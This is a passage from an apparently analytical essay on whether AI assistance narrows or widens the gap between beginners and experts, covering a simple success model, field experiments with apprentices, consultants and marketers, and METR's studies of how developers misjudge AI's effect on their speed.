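The open project could be a new piece of software for a small company. A beginner can't build it alone and an expert rarely can, so AI helps both. But the beginner describes the project well only 30% of the time, and even a reliable AI system fails if it builds the wrong thing. The gap between the expert's and the beginner's chances of success grows from 0.2 to about 0.525.

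The formula also implies that a user does better with AI than without it when *qa* is greater than *s*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *ds*). On the bounded task, this threshold is about 0.35 for the beginner and 0.64 for the expert. An AI system that is right half the time would raise the beginner's success from 0.4 to 0.54 and lower the expert's from 0.9 to 0.86. In this model, someone who notices every failure can never do worse with AI, because she can fall back on her own work.

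If beginners are held back by not noticing errors, they should gain more when someone else catches the errors for them. Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, an AI system produced podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides, and a teaching assistant the students knew checked everything before they saw it. The first half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before.

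The number of exam marks below 60% rose from 6 to 16 out of 85 in the first half and fell from 20 to 9 in the second. Dang and Nguyen take the difference between these changes as the effect, a 24.7 percentage point reduction in the share of low marks. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students. Producing and checking five weeks of materials took only about two and a half hours.

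This is encouraging but weak evidence that checking the materials helps weaker students. Nearly half of the estimated effect comes from the rise in low marks in the first half of the course, and students may have moved revision time to the half with new materials. No students received unchecked versions, so the extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students just as much without checking.

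### What the model leaves out

The model measures success but not time. It would therefore show almost no benefit for the best writers in the writing experiment, who kept their high grades and saved as many minutes as everyone else. It also leaves out the chance to supervise several agents at once, which is the main reason experts gain in Ide and Talamàs's theory.

These cases also assume that users can't choose when to use AI. In the second case, an expert who knew the AI was unreliable would do the task alone and succeed 90% of the time. If the beginner didn't know this and used it, the gap would be 0.544, wider than without AI. Knowing when not to use AI may therefore be an important part of expertise.

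Another simplification is that an expert who solves 90% of all tasks also repairs 90% of the failures she notices. But the AI may fail mostly on hard tasks, where she would struggle too. If it failed on exactly the tasks she can't do, she would succeed on 90% of tasks in the first case, the same as without AI.

Finally, the model leaves out learning, although some call-centre workers seem to have learned from their assistant. Learning could also widen the gap. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) formally models skill and effort over the long run. If skilled people are better at checking AI output, they know where their effort will be useful and may put in more of it, and the population gradually moves towards a high-skilled and a low-skilled group with fewer people in between. If everyone checks equally well, skills cluster around a single level.

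Some findings don't fit the model even after the event:

- At Alibaba, the assistant may have disrupted the way the best workers handled several chats at once. The model has no place for this, since AI can do harm only through failures that the user misses or can't repair.
- The consultants' short course on prompts should have raised *q*, or at least done no harm, yet it may have worsened their work on the brand case.
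- In the experiment by Anand and Idan, the benefit depended more on skill with AI than on knowledge of the subject. The model can represent a student with high *q* and *d* but low *s*, but it can't explain where those abilities come from.

The model can reproduce the Kenyan result, in which one group gained and the other lost. Suppose *qa* is 0.3 for everyone. A weak owner with *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.2 falls to 0.356, while a strong owner with *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.8 rises to 0.636. But with four adjustable numbers, the model can match almost any result, so this match is not evidence that it is right. A test would measure how well each person specifies, notices and repairs before anyone gets AI. Most experiments record only one general measure, such as earlier output or profit.

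### What changes as AI improves?

Greater reliability has opposite effects on the two kinds of task. The table keeps the users from the three cases and changes only *a*.

| AI reliability (*a*) | Bounded task: beginner | Bounded task: expert | Gap | Open project: beginner | Open project: expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
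| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

As AI improves on the bounded task, the second case gradually turns into the first, and the gap disappears when the AI is always right. On the open project, better AI widens the gap because the expert can use it more often. The same new model could therefore narrow the gap between two employees on a bounded task and widen it when they move to an open project.

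The table assumes that users keep noticing the same share of failures. They may notice a smaller share as failures become rare, because checking takes effort and rarely finds one. If reliability on the bounded task rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the expert stops checking, her success falls from 0.972 to 0.95. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues allow for a similar effect, in which people put in less effort with a better tool and may succeed less often as a result.

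AI can also improve by finding out what the user wants. Ide and Talamàs quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects agents to work like a smart employee, "asking for clarification as necessary". In the open project with *a* = 0.8, if the expert's *q* stayed the same, such questions would have to raise the beginner's *q* from 0.3 to about 0.71 to return the gap to its original 0.2. If they raised *q* to 1 for both, the gap would shrink to 0.032, with the beginner at 0.8 and the expert at 0.832.

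How much an AI system's questions can help depends on why the user left something out. The Kenyan stall owner knew that her customers had little money, and one good question could have brought this out. In the hiring test, an agent could have asked how to tell which employees had left. That would have alerted everyone to the missing data, but a designer who knew little about data science might have told the agent to decide for itself. The landlord may not have decided whether she wants a tenant for ten years or the freedom to sell next spring. An AI system can explain what each choice would mean for the contract, but no draft can be correct until she decides.

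## Can AI let a beginner do an expert's job?

Most of the workers in the studies so far used AI for jobs they already had. A support worker who resolves more problems with an AI assistant still has the same job. AI would have a much larger effect on who can do which jobs if it let people do work they had never trained for.

Beginners usually can't do an expert's job because they lack the training. Autor (2024) gives the example of two American jobs that both involve avoiding collisions. Most air traffic controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but crossing guards could not fill in as controllers, who need years of training and earned nearly four times as much in 2022. Autor thinks AI could open some expert work to more people, but the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, quotes him as limiting this to workers with "necessary foundational training". Most crossing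 guards would therefore still be unable to work as air traffic controllers.

Four field experiments have tested how much AI helps people do work outside their usual roles. They do not all use the same standard of success, which matters because a beginner can do far better with AI than without it and still do much worse than an expert.

### Apprentices beyond their curriculum

In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Germany has national curricula and exams for apprentices, so the researchers could tell which tasks lay within the apprentices' training. Each apprentice did a short first task without AI, then one task from the curriculum and two beyond it. The researchers compare the two tasks beyond the curriculum to the work of a software engineer or an IT infrastructure architect.

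The trial randomly assigned participants either to use ChatGPT or to work without internet access, as they do in their exams. The trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), specifies GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the models and allows 20 minutes for each of the three tasks.

AI raised apprentices' scores by 26–44 percentage points, depending on the task, and by 26–31 points on the tasks beyond the curriculum. Brosch and colleagues say this roughly doubled performance. If scores also doubled on the advanced tasks, apprentices with AI still earned only about 50–60% of the marks on them. The study compared them with other apprentices who could not look anything up, so it shows that AI helps people beyond their training, but not that they can replace an engineer. The benefit would probably be smaller in an office where everyone can search the web.

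Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have left a task blank. Suppose 60 out of 100 apprentices attempt a task without AI and earn half the marks, so the average for all 100 is 30%. If 90 attempt it with AI and earn 60% of the marks, the average rises to 54%. The extra attempts alone would account for 15 of those 24 points. Brosch and colleagues found that AI most increased the share of apprentices who gave a real answer on the tasks that the others found hardest, and that those who answered also scored higher with AI.

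After each task, everyone answered four questions about it without AI. The apprentices who had used ChatGPT understood the material no worse than the others, and on several tasks better. This is reassuring, but the comparison was an easy one, because someone who had left the task blank may not have understood much of it.

It is less clear whether existing knowledge increased the benefit. The largest gain was on the task within the curriculum, which suggests it did, but gains also tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices without AI did worst, which suggests the opposite. Earlier schooling made no systematic difference. Apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more, and this was linked mainly to their answers about using AI effectively, rather than about how it works. Anand and Idan found something similar among students, though in both studies the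 ratings may partly reflect confidence.

### Consultants as data scientists

In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group work that the firm would normally assign to a data scientist (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). Of the 573 who began, 487 submitted work for both of their assigned tasks. Some consultants, chosen at random, received GPT-4 and a short course in using it. The others took a course on Google and the websites programmers commonly use, so unlike the apprentices, they could look things up.

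Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write a program that cleans and combines two sets of data and finds the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in an AI-written plan for an analysis, interpret charts and calculate probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to estimate how predictable each match was.

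The designers set tasks that GPT-4 would get wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did them without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants scored below the data scientists' average, according to *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the study.

| Task | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4, consultants who already coded comfortably |
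|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

GPT-4 closed more than three-quarters of the gap between consultants and data scientists in coding, but only about two-fifths in prediction. Consultants who could already code came closest to the data scientists' performance on all three tasks.

The coding score is the share of ten necessary steps that a consultant got right. Only five of the 167 people who submitted the coding task after using GPT-4 reached the correct final answer, and none of the 133 who worked without it did. A program that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong is of little use to a manager who needs the names of five customers.

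The prediction gap, however, may be exaggerated. There was no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far each consultant's result was from the nearest data scientist's. This made the data scientists right by definition, so another data scientist with a different but sound method might also have scored below them.

The earlier version of the study reported that consultants with GPT-4 did as well as the data scientists on coding, because the 14-point gap was within the margin of error. The newer version concludes that the consultants did not match the experts overall, though those with some coding experience matched them on coding and statistics. The BCG Henderson Institute still considers workers with AI close enough to experts to take on tasks they couldn't do before. Whether they are close enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether someone else will check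 the work.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. The result shows only that AI users learned no more than colleagues who did the same tasks without AI, and it is weak evidence about what months of practice would do.

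The experience also made consultants overconfident in GPT-4. Compared with the other group, they rated it 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to solve problems it could not solve, such as finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. Someone who overrates the AI may not look for its mistakes. However, consultants who had overrated GPT-4 before the experiment gained only slightly less from it.

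### Marketers and programmers as writers

If some knowledge of a subject helps people use AI, then AI should be more useful to people from a related occupation than to people from a distant one. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Stanford and Harvard Business School, tested this at IG Group, a British financial trading company. The 78 participants planned an article for the company's website and then wrote it. Some of them, chosen at random, could use an AI tool tailored to the company.

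Rand (2026) describes the three groups in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. Twelve participants were web analysts, who wrote such articles as part of their job. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew the field but did not usually write articles. The remaining 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. The table combines Rand's figures with those in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026). All grades are out of 5.

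| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders planned articles as well as analysts who used it, and better than analysts who didn't. In writing, only the marketing specialists matched the analysts. The technology specialists' articles were no better with AI than without it. Their grades were 3.38 and 3.42, a trivial difference, though the two accounts differ on which grade was the one with AI. Across all participants, AI cut the average time for planning from 63 minutes to 23, and for writing from 87 to 22.

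The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point where AI stops closing the gap. They think planning was easier for outsiders because it follows a template and most people can judge a list of headings. Writing requires many small decisions about tone and emphasis that people learn to make through experience.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by one of the researchers, reports that the technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They treated the articles like technical documentation, removing promotional language and calls to action and cutting the text below the best length for search engines. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

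But Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists pasted in the AI's suggestions. Iavor Bojinov, who co-wrote the first account, told Charter that people in an unfamiliar field perform "at the baseline of the model" and cannot really improve on it. If editing made the articles worse, the technology specialists should have left the AI's draft alone. If they mostly did leave it alone, the marketing specialists must have improved theirs, and a better model would directly improve the technology specialists' articles. Grading an unedited AI draft would help to decide between the two explanations.

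The experiment was also very small. If half the web analysts had AI, their average grade came from about six people. Changing one person's grade from 4 to 2 would lower that average by 0.33, more than half the gap between the analysts and the technology specialists. The similar grades of analysts and marketing specialists are therefore weak evidence that the two groups wrote equally well.

### AI in place of a colleague

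People who lack expertise at work often turn to a colleague who has it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment on whether AI can take that colleague's place. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, and 776 of them provided complete data. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research and development specialist. Participants had access to AI in half of the experimental conditions, using GPT-4 in the earlier workshops and GPT-4o in July.

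Expert graders compared the proposals without knowing who had written them or how. Relative to individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two specialists without it.

AI also seemed to supply some of the missing specialist's perspective. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff working alone tended to propose marketing ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. AI also helped employees who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly did such work.

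A colleague may still be useful for finding outstanding ideas. Graders placed about 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of those from individuals with AI and 6% from individuals without it. The difference between the two groups with AI could be due to chance. People with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. They picked the best of their five about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Their chosen ideas were still better on average because AI had given them better ideas to choose from.

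These participants were not beginners. They had worked at the company for more than ten years on average, and the problems came from their own part of the business, so they resemble IG's marketing specialists more than its programmers. The graders also judged only written proposals. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, which may be enough for a proposal, but the experiment did not test what a researcher contributes when the product has to work in a laboratory.

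### Which comparison matters?

The four experiments support different claims, because they compare people who use AI with different groups.

| Study | AI model | Better than similar people without AI? | As good as specialists without AI? | As good as specialists with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosch and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Yes | Not compared | Not compared |
| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | Close on coding and statistics, mainly for people who could already code | Not compared |
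| Vendraminelli and colleagues | IG's own tool | Yes for plans, no for technology specialists' articles | Yes for plans | Yes for plans, but only marketing specialists for articles |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Yes | Yes on average, compared with a pair | Yes on average, but perhaps with fewer outstanding ideas |

An employer without a specialist mainly needs to know whether a beginner does better with AI than without it. An employer deciding whom to hire needs to compare the beginner with a specialist, who will probably use AI too. At IG, AI also raised the grade of the analysts' own plans, from 3.82 to 4.12.

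No experiment tested a whole job, either. The apprentices had 20 minutes per task and the consultants had 90, and Wiles and colleagues point out that they did not test a data science project from start to finish. A data scientist may also have to decide which question to investigate, find out why the data are incomplete and defend the result months later.

It is also useful to compare novices using AI with AI working alone, because the person may add nothing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes this comparison in tests of biological knowledge. On one test, experts scored 0.33 out of 1 and AI alone scored 0.49, but novices with AI scored only 0.25, about half what the AI scored without them. On two other tests, novices with AI beat the experts (0.41 against 0.31, and 0.28 against 0.22). On a collection of very hard, less structured questions, they also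 beat the best AI system working alone, by 0.28 to 0.21. Novices can add something, but AI alone had the highest score on most of the tests.

### What newer models may have changed

If the consultants repeated the coding task today, they would probably no longer fall short. The task had clear instructions and one correct answer, and the agents of late 2026 can write such a program, run it and correct their own mistakes. People outside software jobs already succeed with Claude Code almost as often as programmers do. GPT-4's specific errors in the statistics task are also poor evidence about current models.

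The prediction task is less certain, because the user had to decide what "predictable" meant and whether the method measured it. In the hiring test with missing data, a much newer agent produced finished models with a hidden error that most people did not notice. A system administrator interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) estimated that AI may complete "60 to 70%" of a task but said the remaining adjustments still take expertise. Better models may raise that percentage, but the beginner still has to recognise what is left.

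Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall at IG to shift as AI improves. A better model would write a better first draft, but a programmer could still delete the parts that make the article effective. AI might help more by explaining why those parts matter. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this approach in tutoring, using AI to put into words what experienced tutors know but find hard to explain.

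Without guidance, novices' replies to students were clearly worse than experts', by an estimated 0.84 on the study's scale. After brief training with the most successful AI-written guidance, the estimated gap was close to zero. Guidance written by people left a gap of about 0.43. These estimates are imprecise, and the other two kinds of AI-written guidance did no better than the human-written guidance. Still, the result suggests that AI can teach outsiders some of the foundational knowledge they lack, so the distance between two occupations may not be fixed.

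Physical work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices did experiments in a real laboratory. Access to AI helped them start tasks and get further through the steps, but did not clearly help them complete the main sequence. Very few people in either group completed it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The novices may also have been too inexperienced to get the most out of the models. Someone with some laboratory training might have asked more precise questions and noticed more wrong answers.

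## Can users tell how much AI helps them?

People who argue about AI often start from their own recent experience with it. Researchers can time people or grade their work to see whether AI helped, but most users have to judge for themselves. Their expertise may affect both how much AI helps them and how much they think it does.

Two common arguments about how expertise affects people's view of AI reach opposite conclusions. The first is that AI impresses people most where they cannot check it. A tax adviser who asks a chatbot about knee surgery may admire the fluent answer, but when she asks about tax, she notices that the answer relies on a repealed rule. If this argument is right, beginners overrate AI. The second is that experts see possibilities that beginners miss. The tax adviser might have an agent search ten years of a client's accounts for overpaid tax, which would not occur to someone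 who doesn't know where overpayments usually occur. In that case, beginners underrate AI because they give it only trivial work.

Both arguments could be true of the same adviser at the same time. They are mostly about knowledge of the subject, but much of the research on attitudes measures knowledge of AI.

### Are people who understand AI keener to use it?

In four surveys reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), between 64% and 74% of respondents guessed that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

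Tully and colleagues then measured AI knowledge, mostly with objective tests, and found the opposite. Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. One study compared 27 countries, and another asked students about using AI for their assignments.

People who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. They also found it more magical, and the researchers think this sense of awe made them want to use it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more were keener. Wanting to use AI is not the same as believing it works well, so these results don't show that AI seems more capable to people who can't check it.

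The pattern is also weaker for chatbots. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI product. The table shows the estimated chance that someone had not used a product in the previous six months.

| | Very low AI knowledge | Very high AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants such as ChatGPT | 27% | 35% |
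| Image generators, design services, productivity tools and health apps | 50% | 82% |

The link for writing assistants was statistically significant with one set of controls but not with another. People with less AI knowledge did clearly try the less familiar products more often.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 people and found that those who rated their own AI literacy higher were more willing to seek out such agents. That may be because people who like AI rate their own literacy higher.

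*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) comes closer to testing how people judge AI when they can't check it. The researchers showed 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality. Participants found the AI predictions highly believable, although they had no evidence the system worked. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones.

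### What people say about AI at work

Programmers can check AI output more easily than most people because they can run the code, and their trust in it has fallen as their use has grown. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% of the roughly 49,000 developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%. Experience with AI's errors may have lowered their trust, but the newer users may also have been more sceptical from the start.

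It is less clear that experienced programmers trust AI less than beginners do. A blog post, *Stack Overflow survey 2025 developers trust AI tools less*, calls experienced developers the most cautious group, but 2.6% of them highly trusted AI output, barely below the 3% of all respondents who did. The respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

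Habits seem to differ more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), which reports a smaller survey, found that experienced developers still consult technical documentation first, while early- and mid-career developers may start with AI. Among weekly AI users, 47% said that lack of trust kept them from learning with it, compared with 38% of daily users. This could be because regular use builds trust or because people who trust AI use it more.

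People who work most closely with AI expect the most from it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, where the study was done. It surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
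|---|---|---|
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |

According to Park, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today, which weakens this evidence that experts see what others miss. They differed about its future and about how much time it saves them now. The staff may save more time because of the kind of work they do and the tools they have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. So the staff's reports have some basis in measured output, though people who join an AI company are also likely to believe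 in its product.

Beliefs about time savings can greatly affect forecasts. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4% among adults and 17.1% among staff, and Park reports that beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference.

Reported savings also rise with education and seniority. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026, found that 59% of those with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. Much of this gap exists because far more people with graduate degrees (74%) than high school graduates (30%) turn to AI in their jobs at least monthly. Among these regular users, about 80% of people with graduate degrees and 67% of high school graduates reported saving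 at least an hour a week.

This seems to conflict with the call-centre study, where the newest and weakest workers gained most. But Lazer and colleagues compared people in different jobs, and a lawyer may have more work that suits a chatbot than a cook does. Nobody measured how long the tasks took, either, so if some groups overestimate their savings more than others, the survey would show a gap even where the true savings are equal.

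### Sixteen programmers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 programmers' beliefs about AI with their actual working times in a small experiment for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

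One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. A regular contributor to such a project often knows where to look for the right file, which a newcomer might need days to find.

The experiment had five steps:

1. The programmers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing faults or adding features. The tasks took two hours on average.
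2. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task. This allowed AI for 136 tasks and ruled it out for 110.
4. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and submitted it to their project, where another programmer normally reviewed it.
5. They reported how long each task had taken, including any changes after the review.

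When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect as the percentage change in average time when AI was allowed. Before any adjustment, the increase was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that AI increased the time by 19%. METR later gave a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

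The result was unexpected. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict it, and offered to pay them for accuracy.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Programmers' prediction before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

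The programmers thought that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI had taken them about 80 minutes with it, but it had actually taken about 119. Their estimate had barely changed after weeks of practice with AI.

### Why did AI slow them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it was no help. They knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were too large and complex for the AI to handle easily. Its code was often not good enough, and the programmers accepted less than 44% of what it produced. Finally, the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

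Even when agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the main part of a task right, they typically left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's style rules. These problems are easy to overlook and may not matter to someone who needs a program for one afternoon, but an open-source project's maintainers would send the work back.

The screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote requests, waited for the AI (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They also spent somewhat more of their time with nothing happening on screen.

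The evidence for individual causes is weak, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few in each. But the general explanation fits the earlier examples of experts who gain little. These programmers were already fast, and checking the AI's work took time they could have spent doing the tasks themselves.

Programmers disagreed about the result as soon as it appeared. lmorchard, who had just spent a month programming with AI, wrote in 2025 that it "directly contradicts my experience". He also objected to the small sample and the unusual setting. The study did have only sixteen participants, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work. They say it doesn't rule out large time savings on new, small projects or on code that the programmer doesn't know.

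Lack of skill with AI does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. People who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part, which is harder to rule out. The programmers also reported their own times, but other ways of measuring time gave similar results.

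The age of the tools now limits the experiment's relevance more than any of these objections do. It covers February to June 2025, and agents have since become far more capable. The experiment's finding about perception may be less outdated, because it depends less on what the AI can do.

### Why didn't they notice?

These programmers could judge the AI's work. They rejected most of its code, and the majority reported making major changes to clean up what they kept. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the difference that AI made.

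To judge that difference, they needed to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, but they did each task only once. Suppose a programmer fixes a fault in an hour with AI and guesses that it would have taken her 75 minutes without it. If it would actually have taken 50, AI slowed her down by ten minutes, but she couldn't tell that from anything she saw during the hour. She can use her expertise to find mistakes in the code, but she can't observe how long the fix would have taken without AI.

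Both popular arguments are about how well people can judge what AI produces, so neither covers the programmers' mistake, which was to misjudge how long their own work would take without it. This suggests that experts may be less easily fooled by a bad answer than beginners, but could be just as wrong about how much time AI saves them. The experiment included no beginners, so it can't confirm this comparison.

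Some participants said that working with AI was less tiring. This may partly explain the gap between reported and measured productivity, since an easy hour can feel shorter than a hard one. The programmer cocoaphony (2025) wrote in *AI makes them slower* that the gap matched his own experience and was more important than the slowdown itself.

When people estimate how much time AI saves them, they may also remember how quickly the first answer came and forget the time they spent making it work. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* reports interviews with 14 system administrators and other IT staff. One said that AI gave him the code and steps for a job in 15 to 30 minutes, when the job used to take three or four days. But the interviewees also described rewriting requests, explaining the same context repeatedly and testing the results.

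Their idea of a normal pace had changed too. One interviewee said that going back to manual research felt bad because it was so much slower. If work without AI comes to feel unbearably slow, people may overestimate how long it used to take.

### When programmers refused to work without AI

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more programmers and a wider range of projects. Ten original participants returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they completed more than 800 tasks. The method was much the same, but the pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results but warned that they were unreliable.

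| Participants | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a sizeable time saving, no effect or a small slowdown. But METR thinks AI probably did save programmers time by early 2026, and more than these figures suggest. Its main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

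Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Others joined but kept certain tasks out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% said they had done this. One programmer avoided tasks he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, because it would be too painful if the coin toss required him to do them without AI.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four. With AI, all ten take 65 hours instead of 100, a saving of 35%. If she submits only the first six to the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%. Even if they do everything else correctly, they will underestimate how much AI helps her because the experiment excludes the tasks where it saves the most time.

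Refusal can also distort the result after the coin toss. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI will be too short, making AI look less useful than it is.

The lower pay probably made refusal more common, though METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The programmers withheld tasks because they expected AI to save a lot of time on them, but the first experiment showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. Including the missing tasks would therefore raise the estimate only if the programmers could at least tell which tasks AI helps with most.

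Programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would save them time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and found an average time saving of 6%. The saving was modestly higher on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour (12%) than on the rest (5%). But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were.

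TFD also made a rough guess at the missing data. If half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and AI helped the missing ones about as much as the best cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving, but the true figure could still be higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that the programmers submitted.

Agents also complicate this kind of experiment because a programmer can start one on a task and work on something else while it runs. Several participants found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Someone who finishes three tasks in three hours might report one hour for each, or three hours for each. METR had programmers work on the coin-toss tasks one at a time, so the experiment may also miss much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

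### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

Because experiments had become difficult to do, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how AI changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. People can save a lot of time on tasks that were hardly worth doing, such as making a polished display of data that nobody needed.

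METR asked about value in three ways:

- How long would it have taken you to produce work of equal value without AI?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

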